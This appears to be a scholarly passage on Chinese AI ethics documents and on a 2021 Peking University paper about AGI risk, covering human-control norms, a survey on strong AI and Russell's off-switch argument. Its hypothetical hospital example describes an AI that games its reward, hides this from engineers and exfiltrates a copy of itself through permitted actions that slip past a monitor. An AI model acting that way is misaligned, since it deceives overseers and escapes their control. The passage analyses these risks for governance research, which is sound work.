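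Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the committee's principles with those of the European Commission's expert group. They argue that the Chinese approach is practical, starting from what AI is doing rather than speculating about what it might become. They attribute this to close contact between Chinese leaders and scientists and to central planning. They also note that the Chinese principles use soft language. For example, the European text requires systems to be transparent, while the Chinese one says developers should keep improving transparency.

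This is a convincing account of most of the document, but it overlooks the sentence at the end of the eighth principle, which is about what AI might become. Fung and Etienne also treat loss of control as a fear of Western societies, and contrast it with a Chinese vision of robots as assistants and companions. Jiang Xiaoyuan, however, had been warning Chinese newspaper readers about loss of control since 2015. The sentence was marginal in the national principles, as Jiang was in the Chinese debate, but both show that such concerns were also present in China, including in an official document.

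### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

The committee published its Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021. They are meant to put the 2019 principles into practice, and they apply to individuals as well as organisations. Most of the 25 articles are very short.

CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), lists six basic norms that apply to everyone. They concern human welfare, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical education. Eighteen specific norms apply to particular groups, with five for officials and managers, four for researchers, four for suppliers and five for users. For instance, researchers should improve the quality of their data and avoid bias, and suppliers should tell customers when a product uses AI.

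The Norms contain no penalties, and CSET's translators point out that the document doesn't explain how anyone would enforce them. The committee is responsible for interpreting the Norms and guiding their use. Companies, universities and government departments "may" write more detailed rules. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, labels its copy, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as proposed and not yet enacted. That is misleading, because the Norms are soft law and, under their last article, took effect on the day of publication.

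### The right to stop a system

The fourth basic norm, Article 3(IV), has attracted the most attention. It starts with the power of humans to make their own decisions. People may accept or reject AI services, and may withdraw from an interaction with AI or stop an AI system at any time. The next sentence, in CSET's translation, is "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

The first two rights clearly belong to users. A patient can refuse a diagnosis by machine, and a customer can leave a chatbot and ask for a person. The right to stop a system is harder to assign. If one customer could switch off a bank's fraud detection, every other customer would lose its protection. If users may stop only their own use of a system, the right adds little to the right to withdraw. Otherwise, it belongs to operators, regulators or humanity in general. The committee wrote "humans" throughout and did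 not distinguish between these groups.

The specific norms add some practical detail. Under Article 16, suppliers must give users simple ways to choose or quit an AI mode, and under Article 19, people must respect the right of others not to use AI at all. Companies could build products that put these rights into practice. Article 17 comes closer to covering how to stop a whole system. It calls on suppliers to monitor their systems, prepare for emergencies and help the relevant bodies intervene when something goes wrong.

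All of this assumes that a system will stop when told to. People could keep the right to stop a system after losing the ability to do so, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. For the right to remain useful, researchers would have to find out whether very capable systems would let people interrupt them, and how to design systems that do. The Norms ask researchers to improve "controllability", along with transparency, reliability and several other qualities, without elaborating.

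The translations differ in ways that affect the argument. CSET's translation includes a right to "terminate" an AI system's operation, while the version that AGORA copied uses "suspend". More importantly, CSET's translation puts human control in a separate sentence, which makes it sound like an additional and much larger demand. The other version puts it at the end of a single long sentence, where it sounds like a summary of the rights before it.

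The translation in AGORA also uses the phrase "meaningful human control", though the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". The phrase is common in the debate on autonomous weapons, where it means that a person makes the decision rather than just approving whatever the machine suggests. The translation first appeared on the website of Zeng's research centre, so it probably shows how Zeng, a member of the committee, understood the norm or wanted foreigners to understand it.

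### Neither underestimate nor exaggerate

Article 3(VI), on ethical education, tells people to understand ethical issues objectively and to "not underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks". Hardly anyone could disagree with this, but applying it to superintelligence requires knowing how large the risk is, and people disagreed about that. William Yang Wang, the sceptic of 2015, and Jiang could each have cited the article against the other.

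The article's warning against exaggerating risk was easier to apply than its warning against underestimating it. Tan had already given legislators a clear example of exaggeration, the belief that robots would soon enslave people, but nobody had given them an equally clear example of underestimating a risk from advanced AI. A cautious university official could have cited the article to discourage a lecture on human extinction. A scientist could also have cited it when asking for research money, since the committee had given both errors equal weight. There is no sign that either of them did so.

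The word "ethical" limits the article further. Bias and invasion of privacy are clearly ethical risks, but a machine that copies itself to another server to avoid a shutdown is primarily a technical failure, and an engineer might reasonably think the article did not apply to it.

### An early warning or a user's right

Sheehan reads the sentence on human control as the first hint that specific worries about frontier AI safety were entering policy discussion in China. He notes that keeping AI under human control is a central concern of people who work on AI safety. But he is cautious about the sentence's importance because the Norms did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership. Some people abroad who worried about human extinction were surprised at how much of the document seemed to touch on their concern, although it never mentions extinction. Others thought it was hollow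 and amounted to telling people to do good things.

The rest of the text gives this reading some support. Under Article 8, managers should strengthen "bottom-line thinking", a Party phrase for preparing for the worst case, and should study potential risks, monitor them systematically and build an early-warning mechanism. Under Article 10, researchers should not carry out AI research that violates ethics. Zhou Zhihua, who thought nobody should build strong AI, could have asked for that article to cover it. The reading also fits the circumstances, since Huang sat on the committee and co-wrote the paper on the dangers of AGI with Gao Wen and others in the same year.

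The committee's stated motives suggest that it was concerned with privacy and fairness rather than loss of control. In its announcement, the committee wrote that it had fully considered society's concerns about "privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness, and so on". Article 1 gives the aim as avoiding bias, discrimination and leaks of private information, and even the early-warning mechanism in Article 8 is for "ethical risks". The Norms also treat all AI alike. Rules meant to prevent a loss of control would have to address how capable a system is, because the harm from a system that cannot be stopped could range from a nuisance to a catastrophe depending on its capability.

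Another, more ordinary explanation for the sentence is that the committee was filling a gap when it turned its principles into more detailed norms. The European expert group's 2019 requirements included human agency and oversight, which the group applied to existing systems, but none of the eight Chinese principles of that year had this subject in its title. A rule that people should be able to overrule a machine is useful for loan decisions and medical diagnosis, and a drafter can support it without having any view about superintelligence.

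On balance, the user-rights reading fits the document better. It explains the order of the rights in Article 3(IV), the specific norms that follow and the committee's stated aims. It explains "always under human control" less well, because a customer's right to leave a chatbot doesn't require all AI to remain under human control forever. Most likely, the committee wrote a norm about ordinary products in words broad enough to cover much more, and at least one or two members knew that. Their breadth allowed Xi's government to reuse the words for a different purpose in 2023.

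The 2019 principles are a better candidate than the 2021 Norms for the first hint of attention to AGI risk. They mention future and more advanced AI and call for research on its risks, while the Norms call only for the study of potential risks "during the development of AI". In the Norms, the committee added a sentence on control but dropped the one on future systems. It never published a text that combined the two and addressed how people can keep control of AI much more advanced than today's.

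### What the standards bodies wrote

Technical standards bodies sometimes came closer to discussing the mechanisms that worry safety researchers. In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, issued a white paper on AI standards. The title page of the Chinese original, 中国电子技术标准化研究院's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), lists 30 contributors, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation, Huawei, Baidu, Tencent and the Chinese branches of IBM and Intel.

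Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China highlights a passage in the white paper on the need to regulate and assess systems that directly affect the safety of humanity and of life and "may constitute threats to humans". Concordia AI takes this as a sign that the drafters saw a broad range of threats. That may be right, but the passage also describes driverless cars and surgical robots, which can kill someone without having general intelligence. Most of the contributors probably had such machines in mind, since so many manufacturers were involved.

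A working group of TC260, the information security committee, wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, which CSET translated. According to Concordia AI, the group worried that "emergence" in AI algorithms could worsen the black-box problem, and that "autonomy" could lead to algorithms that improve themselves.

*Emergence* means that a whole system does things its designers did not put into any of its parts. If an AI system acquires abilities this way, its developers may not know what to test for. Self-improvement is the first step of an intelligence explosion. A technical working group named it as a source of danger in 2019, but the ministry's expert committee did not mention it in either its 2019 or its 2021 text.

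An algorithm can improve itself without coming close to superintelligence, as a spam filter does when it keeps learning from new messages. This can still cause a security problem, because the filter in use next month is no longer the one that inspectors approved. An information security committee had good reason to worry about this more modest case. Its paper also catalogues existing Chinese standards and describes security innovations by Chinese technology companies and IBM, which is mostly work on familiar threats. These were discussion papers, so nobody had to comply with them.

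### The first binding rules

Soon after the Norms, a different part of the state, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the country's first binding rules specifically for AI. One regulation covered recommendation algorithms and another covered deepfakes, officially called "deep synthesis" in China. Sheehan describes both as rules about AI's role in creating and spreading content online.

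The regulation on recommendation algorithms covers the software that chooses which posts, videos and products people see. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations and may not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator. The deepfake regulation requires companies to label synthetic images, audio and video that might mislead the public, and to make sure people consent before anyone edits their face or voice.

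The *anquan* evaluations under both regulations were about content and citizens' rights, so inspectors had no reason to check whether an algorithm could deceive its developers or resist a shutdown. The omission made little difference for these products, because hardly any recommendation system in 2022 could have done either.

The law now required companies to let users turn off recommendation feeds, which is almost the same right as the Article 3(IV) right to withdraw from an interaction with AI. No binding rule before 2023 made the sentence on human control a legal requirement.

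## The 2021 paper on the safety risks of AGI

In June 2021, three months before the national expert committee published its norms on human control, seven computer scientists at Peking University published "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", a seven-page paper on how AGI could go wrong. Liu and colleagues go well beyond the official documents. They describe an AI that improves itself until humans can no longer understand it, doubt that early tests would reveal what it will do later, and expect catastrophe as the default result of an intelligence explosion. Writing in Logogram, Karson Elmgren calls the paper one of the earliest substantial discussions of AGI by Chinese researchers, but finds it meandering and confused.

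### Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and the academy's project

Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen wrote the paper. Senior researchers usually come last in computer science author lists, and most of the paper's authority came from Huang and Gao. Gao was a specialist in video coding and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and had lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2018. Huang led BAAI and sat on the expert committee.

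The paper is the best evidence of what Gao thought about AGI risk before 2023, but it does not show which author wrote which part, and its ideas about brain-like machines are recognisably Huang's. Gao at least found the subject respectable enough, and the argument sound enough, to sign the paper.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consultancy project on the *anquan* and "autonomous and controllable" (自主可控) development of new-generation AI. "Autonomous and controllable" usually describes technology that China can build and run without foreign suppliers. The paper, however, uses "autonomous" (自主) to describe the machine, and examines what might happen if AI became independent.

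The project's other papers were closer to what its title suggests. Fang Binxing, a leading Chinese specialist in network security, co-wrote two of them. Fang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略* ("Security Threats of AI-Enabled Network Attacks and Countermeasures"), cover automated denial-of-service attacks, convincing impersonation and malicious code that picks its targets. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Cyberspace Security Defense*, propose using AI to detect such attacks. The same issue carried a study of cooperating drones and other unmanned vehicles, *多无人系统协同中的人工智能安全探索* (2021) ("Exploring AI Safety in Multi-Unmanned-System Cooperation"), from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Tongji University. It describes research on the AI safety problems of these systems as still in its infancy.

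The journal belongs to the academy, so the authors were writing for people who advise the government. The journal received the paper on 7 April and a revised version on 25 April. Eighteen days is a short time for review and revision, which may help explain why the paper leaves some points unresolved.

### How AGI differs from existing AI

Liu and colleagues distinguish AGI from weak AI, and say that better weak AI algorithms alone will never produce AGI. They say AGI need not look human, and could have biological instincts and a way of reasoning entirely its own, which would make it a "machine with a soul". They expect that within 20 years researchers will be able to analyse animal and human brains in much finer detail, and hope that Huang's neurocomputer will then provide the hardware for AGI.

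The authors were preparing for AGI in the form of an artificial brain, which Huang wanted to build. They don't mention language models, although OpenAI had released GPT-3 a year earlier and Huang's institute, BAAI, was already building its own large language model, Wudao.

They summarise four Chinese views of AGI. Zhang Bo thought existing methods were flawed and real AI was still very distant. The mathematician Xu Zongben expected decades of work on fundamentally mathematical problems. Zhou Zhihua advised against pursuing strong AI, and Huang replied that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence. The authors don't formally choose between these views, but in practice they side with Huang. They call for safeguards and codes of conduct for researchers, which makes sense only if the research goes ahead. The Chinese text also describes AGI as a machine that people want and "are creating"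 (正在创造), though an English translation mentions only the desire.

### Three sources of risk

The first source of risk is models that nobody can explain. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a neurocomputer that diagnoses a patient. Doctors can estimate from past results how often it is right, but if they don't know which facts about the patient it used, they have little reason to trust it in this case. Interference could also change what the system is doing without anyone noticing. As a parallel, the paper mentions image generators that leave out things that are too hard for them to draw.

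Unreliable algorithms and hardware are a more familiar problem. The authors mention a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. They also mention a Wall Street "flash crash" that they say was caused by a false assumption in trading software and cost more than a trillion dollars. They expect hackers to attack AGI once it is widely used. Machines don't need general intelligence to have these problems, but an AGI that ran many things at once could spread the damage further.

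The distinctive part of the paper concerns what its authors call the uncontrollability of "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识). Their argument goes as follows:

1. To build an AGI that develops itself, engineers need a starting system and rules for how it will evolve.
2. People can control the starting system well.
3. The AGI can design new rules of evolution for itself, perhaps far more efficiently than people can.
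4. Each improvement speeds up later ones, until the AGI is far beyond human understanding.

None of these steps requires consciousness. The authors discuss it only in the next paragraph, where they say that a conscious AGI could share information with others, understand everything it sees and hears, and gradately take over human activities. They add that courts or lawmakers would have to decide whether it was a legal subject or somebody's property. They also claim that AGI's computing power is unlimited in theory. This is an exaggeration, since any computer needs energy and hardware, but their argument requires only a machine much more capable than people.

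In Logogram, Elmgren matches the three sources to an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to check and monitor a system, robustness means that it works under unexpected conditions, and specification means giving it the right goal. The match is good for explanation and reliability, but loose for consciousness. A machine could have a badly specified goal and never improve itself, and the argument about self-improvement isn't about what goal the machine has.

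### Ability, motivation and behaviour

Liu and colleagues promise an assessment system for AGI risk in their abstract, but they provide only three subjects to consider, with no scale, threshold or way to combine the results.

To explain *ability*, the paper uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape in which the height of the ground represents how hard a task is for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks they can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself. People control how algorithms develop until then, but afterwards computers take over the work, and nobody can guarantee that the algorithms they design will always be reliable.

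Under *motivation*, the authors ask whether a system will keep obeying. They see no need to worry about a weak AI that people can control, but they cite Bostrom's treacherous turn to describe what might happen once AI surpasses people and is conscious. Much of the passage is about issues that concern people's motives more than the machine's, such as AI weapons and the fair distribution of what AI produces.

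*Behaviour* is the most original of the three because it borrows the principal–agent problem from economics. A principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and may have different interests. With AGI, people are the principal and the AGI is the agent. The AGI can work out its own strategies from what it knows, including what it knows about people, and *Behaviour* gives this as its reason for distrusting early tests.

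Suppose a hospital group builds a general system to run its cancer trials and asks it to raise the survival rate. Engineers first find that it can read scans, design trials and write software, but these abilities don't show whether it has reached the critical point. They then find that it can improve its own learning algorithm better than they can. This means it has reached that point, and they can no longer vouch for the methods it uses.

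Next they consider the system's motivation. The hospital wants better treatments, but the system could also raise the survival rate by enrolling healthier patients. While the system is weak, the engineers notice this and correct it. Once it is more capable and understands that they will correct it, their interference becomes an obstacle to raising the survival rate. It would then have a reason to hide what it was doing, whether or not it was conscious.

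Finally, suppose the system passes 20 tests without a fault, and the engineers began with even odds that it was loyal or deceptive. If a deceptive system would pass every test as reliably as a loyal one, the odds are still even. But if a deceptive system would give itself away in one test out of ten, it had only a 12% chance of passing all 20, and the probability that this system is deceptive falls to about 11%. The paper is therefore right that behavioural methods "may fail", but they are useless only if a deceptive system almost never gives itself away, so its claim that early tests cannot support any reasonable prediction is too strong.

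This assessment would show the hospital that it shouldn't rely on a clean record alone. The hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to switch the system on, because the authors don't say how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

### Defences at the research stage

Liu and colleagues first recommend making models easier to explain. They want researchers to base AGI on cognitive neuroscience and on *meta-learning*, in which a system learns how to learn so that it doesn't start each new task from scratch. They also want a mathematical theory of why deep learning works, and list several possible approaches, including information theory and the study of how well models generalise.

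The second recommendation is to strictly control an AGI's underlying values. The authors think this is very hard to do through the source code, so they divide the system into a value network and an action network, which chooses what to do under the value network's guidance. They admit that engineers could hardly limit the value network's reasoning, and propose explicit rules for the action network to prevent wrong behaviour in each action.

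This design can miss harm that comes from a series of permitted actions. The hospital system might be allowed to send an email, change a schedule and rent computer time, even if together these actions moved a copy of the system outside the hospital. The paper proposes a second safeguard that partly covers this case. It would use trusted computing, a family of techniques for checking that a computer behaves as expected, to follow the AGI's actions over time and interrupt it when they no longer fit the right values.

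But the paper has just argued that behaviour is poor evidence about AGI. In the paper's defence, a monitor only has to recognise a harmful action in progress, which is easier than predicting one years ahead. It would still have to interpret what a much more intelligent system was doing, and that system would have to be unable to disable it. The paper doesn't discuss either condition.

Their third recommendation, standardisation, has much less to do with loss of control. They want standard model components, training methods, datasets and safety guarantees. The main benefits they give for the first two are faster chips, easier transfer of models and results that others can reproduce. In the passage on safety guarantees, they call for clear and enforceable standards for design, training and operation, and describe these as the strongest protection against AGI's risks, but give no examples.

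### Defences at the application stage

The part on applications begins with dangers that people cause: deepfake videos, careless design and malicious third-party software. The paper also mentions airliner accidents in which the autopilot was faulty and the crew couldn't switch to manual control. These accidents illustrate well, on a small scale, why being able to take over matters, but the paper uses them only to argue for putting safety first in design.

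For superintelligence, they turn to Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives in advance:

- *Direct specification* means writing down rules or goals. Rules such as Asimov's leave "harm" and "human" undefined. A goal can also go wrong, since a machine told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.
- *Domesticity* means giving the machine limited ambitions, so that it keeps its own activity within set bounds. The Chinese term, 驯化, also means taming an animal.
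- *Augmentation* means starting with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent. Its motives may not survive the change.
- *Indirect normativity* means specifying a process by which the machine works out the right standards for itself.

The authors explain the difficulties of the first and third methods quite clearly, but they don't criticize domesticity or indirect normativity or say which of the four methods they prefer. They also put the choice of motives under the application stage, although they write that people must choose them "in advance". Once in use, a treacherous AGI would already have a reason to resist changes to its motives.

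The authors also want to load human values into AGI, because nobody can foresee every situation or watch an AI's motives continuously. They discuss evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and whole-brain emulation, for which they cite Huang's 2015 essay. Emulation would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model, with high-throughput microscopes and supercomputers.

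The last recommendations are to cooperate internationally and train more people, "especially local talent". The authors point to a declaration on AI that 25 European countries signed in 2018, and argue that sharing research would make it easier to respond to surprises. The people they want trained include entrepreneurs who can promote AGI commercially. The authors don't consider whether faster commercial development might leave less time for safety.

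### The "default result"

In the most quoted passage, at the end of the paper, Liu and colleagues write that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". The Chinese is more emphatic than this English translation, since it combines "inevitably" (必然) with a phrase that literally means "certain disaster" (确定性灾难).

"Default" means what happens if nobody takes effective precautions. The paper therefore predicts that an intelligence explosion would harm an unprepared world, and it doesn't allow for the possibility that the world might escape by luck. It doesn't predict that AGI will destroy humanity, and it immediately calls on people to prevent this outcome.

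This is stronger than the claim they borrowed. The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs Bostrom's thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible" default outcome of an intelligence explosion. In his account, the argument relies on the premises that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resources on earth, including people, and that its intelligence would not determine its goals. Bostrom adds that more resources help with almost any goal. Liu and colleagues state neither of Betz's premises in full, so a reader who met the argument only in their paper would find a very confident conclusion and little of the reasoning behind it.

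They propose designing a "controlled" intelligence explosion with the necessary initial conditions, so that the results always remain acceptable. This resembles the publisher's summary of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where the question is whether people could "engineer initial conditions" to make an explosion survivable and achieve a "controlled detonation". The resemblance is harder to see in the English translation of the Chinese paper, which has "initial foundations" instead. The paper recommends what the summary poses as a question, but doesn't explain how anyone could do it. Its advice is also very different from Zhou's, because the authors want people to prepare for an explosion and steer it, and don't propose ruling one out.

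Just before this passage, the authors write that AGI should serve people passively and not learn actively. Taken literally, this would forbid the "learning to learn" that they recommended earlier. But the Chinese sentence begins with the privacy of human society, so they may only mean that an AGI shouldn't collect private information on its own initiative. That reading resolves the contradiction, but it leaves the sentence with little value as a limit on self-improvement.

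### Twenty-three references

Thirteen of the paper's 23 references are in Chinese, nine are by foreign authors or bodies, and one is an English article by Huang, who wrote or co-wrote four of the 23. The authors cite Bostrom five times and no other source more than once. They borrow his treacherous turn, his definition of superintelligence, his four ways of choosing an AI's motives and his requirements for brain emulation. They cite the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, only for Moravec's landscape.

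Liu and colleagues give one sentence of their introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. They credit it to a team at OpenAI, although most of the researchers, including Amodei, worked elsewhere at the time. The paper could have helped them more than any of their other references, because it describes specific faults in learning systems, such as a robot that earns its reward by a trick its designers didn't intend, and suggests experiments on them. Liu and colleagues took their account of dangerous motives from a philosopher and left out these engineering problems, which a laboratory could have started on immediately.

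The word *anquan* also causes trouble in the introduction. The authors cite the United States' creation of an "AI *anquan* commission" as evidence that the whole world was studying AGI's dangers. This was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which was mainly concerned with American security and competition with other countries. By leaving out "national", they made it sound like a commission on safe AI.

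The four views of AGI and the design of the neurocomputer come from Chinese scientists. Other Chinese references, such as a survey of rocket failures and a law article on high-speed trading, supply facts. The sources for the account of how a superintelligence might deceive people are almost all foreign. The reference list includes none of the Chinese authors who had warned the public about AI, such as Jiang Xiaoyuan and Zhao Tingyang, even though Jiang had argued in 2015 that rebellious machines would hide their abilities.

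That omission fits the 2021 paper's remark that Chinese academia and industry rarely (很少; the English translation has only "less") considered the value of AGI safety, and that China lagged behind the international frontier. A year earlier, Wang Yanyu, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had reached a similar conclusion. His *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020) called the subject a field that urgently needed opening up. He included strong AI among the major risks of the future and doubted that ethical codes and corporate self-regulation could contain such risks. Both papers argued for more work of the kind their authors did, but for different reasons, since Wang studied the history of science and the 2021 authors built machines.

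### Elmgren's criticisms

Elmgren's most serious objection in Logogram is that the authors use "consciousness" to mean different things. In one place it is the quality that lets a machine escape control, and in another it is something researchers should help AGI develop. He thinks the second use may refer to the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples.

The problem is worse in the Chinese text, which uses the same expression, "autonomous consciousness", for a danger in the section on risk and for part of the goal in the section on meta-learning. In the latter, the authors hope AGI will "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do. They put the second use in quotation marks, perhaps to show that they meant it loosely. But a policy adviser who read both sections would reasonably ask whether the advice the academy paid for was to prevent autonomous consciousness or to create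 it. The argument about self-improvement still holds because it doesn't depend on the term.

Elmgren also doubts that meta-learning would make models easier to explain. He guesses that the authors prefer one general learning mechanism to many special ones, but objects that the general one might be more abstract and harder to interpret. The Chinese text suggests a slightly different idea, that a simulation of how people learn would be easier to explain because it would be mathematical and human-like. His doubt applies to this version too, because neural networks are already mathematical yet hard to explain, and researchers don't understand human learning well enough to explain other systems with it. Huang had even recommended the neurocomputer because engineers could build it before they understood intelligence.

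Elmgren's third example is the passage on values. The authors call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to load human values, then say that reproducing the way people acquired their values would be extremely difficult and would work only in an emulated brain. Elmgren takes this as a sudden reversal, which is a little unfair, partly because of the translation. In the Chinese, evolutionary algorithms "may be one" feasible route. The authors then seem to move to another route, copying the mechanism that produced values in humans, which they consider suited only to a copy of a human brain, though they should have marked the change of subject.

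A deeper fault in the method is that somebody must write a score that reflects human values before the search begins, because an evolutionary algorithm generates rules at random, scores them and keeps the best. If people could write such a score reliably, most of the problem would already be solved. Bostrom had warned that a powerful search might satisfy the formal test and still miss what people intended, but Liu and colleagues adopted the method without including his warning.

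Elmgren concludes that the discussion of values doesn't feel like a serious attempt to propose research, which is fair for that section. The combination of explicit rules, monitoring and interruption is more serious, and Elmgren compares the paper's strategies with Western work on controlling AI systems that people don't trust. An engineer could at least start building and testing this combination, though the paper gives almost none of the details.

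### Who read it

The journal's figures are of little use for measuring the paper's influence. One of its web pages for the paper shows 23,817 visits and another shows 5,784, and neither gives figures by year. Both show zero citations, which is too low because at least one later study quotes the paper. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that Chinese researchers took up its proposals.

People who already cared about AGI safety made the clearest use of the paper before 2023. Concordia's founder Brian Tse, Kwan Yee Ng and several others contributed to an English translation. In February 2022, a Concordia research analyst gave a talk at a Stanford Existential Risks Initiative conference and described the paper as a sign of growing Chinese interest in AI safety. He quoted a recommendation in the same words as the translation, so at least part of the translation probably existed by then. He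 emphasised that Gao and Huang sat on a committee that advised on national AI policy. He also said that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on robustness and interpretability rather than on how to give machines the right goals.

The sentence on the intelligence explosion later circulated more widely than the rest of the paper. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, put it first in their list of Chinese statements on safety. They also quote Fang Binxing, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems might one day harm people to defend their own "right to survive". So a second contributor to the academy's project had considered machines turning against humans, though his papers for it were about network security.

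Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say they did not try to describe the whole debate. They nevertheless write that "top Chinese scientists" discuss intelligence explosions. Among the Chinese statements they quote, only the one from the 2021 paper uses the term "intelligence explosion".

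## Surveys, translations and lectures, 2020 to 2022

According to the 2021 paper on AGI, Chinese researchers rarely considered the safety of such systems. The month it came out, Zeng Yi was running a survey in which most of the Chinese participants said that strong AI poses existential risks to humans. These findings are compatible, since people can agree that something is dangerous and never work on it. Over the next year and a half, the idea of AGI risk spread further through a translated book, a few lectures and some well-known scientists, while Chinese laboratories mostly studied other problems.

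### Zeng Yi and Kang Sun's survey

Zeng, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, ran the survey with Kang Sun, a research fellow at his Center for Long-term AI. Huang Tiejun joined the early discussions and helped them reach professional bodies. Zeng and Sun collected every answer between 18 May and 14 July 2021 but published the results only in March 2023, in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The answers therefore show what respondents thought before ChatGPT, but they were published too late to affect the debate before 2023.

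The questionnaire had 13 questions. Zeng and Sun put it on an open online platform and shared it on WeChat, in friend groups and on their own feeds. They received 1,049 responses and discarded 17 as invalid. Of the remaining 1,032 participants, about 14% were AI scholars, 15% developed AI technology, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other jobs. The participants included 63 people with honours, such as fellowships, from BAAI or one of three Chinese professional associations. Everyone answered anonymously and could skip questions.

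Zeng and Sun used "strong AI" to cover both superintelligence and AGI that can complete every task a human can. Their definition doesn't mention consciousness, so it suits questions about safety better than Zhou Zhihua's does. Some participants still argued that strong AI was impossible because machines could never be conscious.

| Question | Yes, all participants | Yes, participants with honours |
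|---|---|---|
| Can strong AI be achieved? | Over 76% in AI research and development, with no significant difference in other fields | 80.65% |
| Should it be developed? | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Does it pose existential risks to humans? | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Can it coexist harmoniously with humans? | 68.5% to 69% | 69.35% |
| Are humans willing to coexist harmoniously with it? | 68.5% to 69% | 75.81% |

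The table gives a range for coexistence because Zeng and Sun report 68.51% and 68.99% but swap the two figures between passages.

The share of participants who thought that strong AI poses an existential risk and the share who thought that people should develop it add up to about 145%, so if nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45% held both views. Zhou's position, that researchers should leave strong AI alone, was a minority view in this group. Humanities and social science scholars were the least keen on development, but 63.64% of them still favoured it, which works out at 35 out of 55.

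Zeng and Sun asked participants an open question about the risks, and they mentioned uncontrollability most often. Many also wrote about unemployment and inequality, and some about machines enslaving or replacing people. Participants with honours gave more specific reasons, including competition with humans for resources and people's inability to constrain what such a system does. When asked about benefits, 73% of participants described at least one, most often higher productivity, and 23% left the question blank.

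The most popular answer for when strong AI would arrive was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun write that around 90% of participants saw the period after 2120 as more promising, but this misdescribes their figures. The 89.08% they report includes everyone who chose any date, whether 2120 or earlier or "after 2120". The remaining 11% or so expected strong AI never to arrive.

They also conclude that Chinese participants may expect strong AI later than foreign experts do. They compare their 89% with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which AI experts gave 2109 as the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely. The comparison doesn't work, because Walsh's figure is a level of confidence and theirs is a share of people. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a study for CSET, cites an older international survey in which Chinese researchers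 expected human-level AI sooner than Americans did. Among researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, the median Chinese forecast was 28 years, against 76 years for Americans.

### What such a sample can show

The survey doesn't show what share of Chinese scientists, or of the Chinese public, feared strong AI in 2021. People chose whether to open the link, and those who cared about the subject were more likely to do so. Many received it from Zeng's team or its friends, who presumably knew more about AI ethics than most people. Having a thousand responses doesn't correct for this, because a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

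The subgroups are also small. Zeng and Sun's percentages imply that 44 of the 61 participants with honours saw an existential risk, compared with about 42 at the average rate for the whole sample, so there is no sign that distinguished scientists worried more than other participants. Few participants with honours seem to have felt any urgency. When Zeng and Sun asked them for the highest animal level that autonomous AI could reach by 2030, only three of 62 chose humans, while 13 chose the fruit fly.

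The question "Do you think Strong AI poses existential risks to human?" also covers neither how likely the disaster is nor when it might come. A participant who put the chance at one in a thousand and one who put it at one in two could both say yes. More than a third of the participants must have said both that strong AI poses existential risks and that it can live in harmony with people, so many of them probably meant that a disaster was possible, not that they expected one. The questions on harmony reflect Zeng's own approach. The published results don't cover whether people should solve the control problem before anyone builds strong AI, as Jiang Xiaoyuan had demanded in 2015.

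Even so, several hundred people, many of them working in AI, said in the survey that strong AI posed an existential risk. This is useful evidence that some Chinese researchers knew of the idea before ChatGPT and were willing to say they believed it. But Zeng and Sun didn't ask whether any of them had changed their work because of it.

### Stuart Russell in China

Many of the participants who explained their worry wrote that people would not be able to control the machine. Stuart Russell was the most prominent visitor to offer Chinese researchers a technical approach to that problem. On 27 November 2019, he gave a one-hour lecture at Tsinghua University, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in which he argued that the field needed a fundamental change of direction (Russell, 2019). He wanted engineers to build machines that are explicitly uncertain about what people really want, instead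 of machines that pursue whatever objective someone gives them.

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley had shown why this uncertainty could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a machine has a plan but doesn't know the plan's value to its owner, *U*. It can carry out the plan, which is worth the average of *U*, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or ask its owner, who will stop the plan if *U* is negative. Asking keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones, so it is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than either of the other choices.

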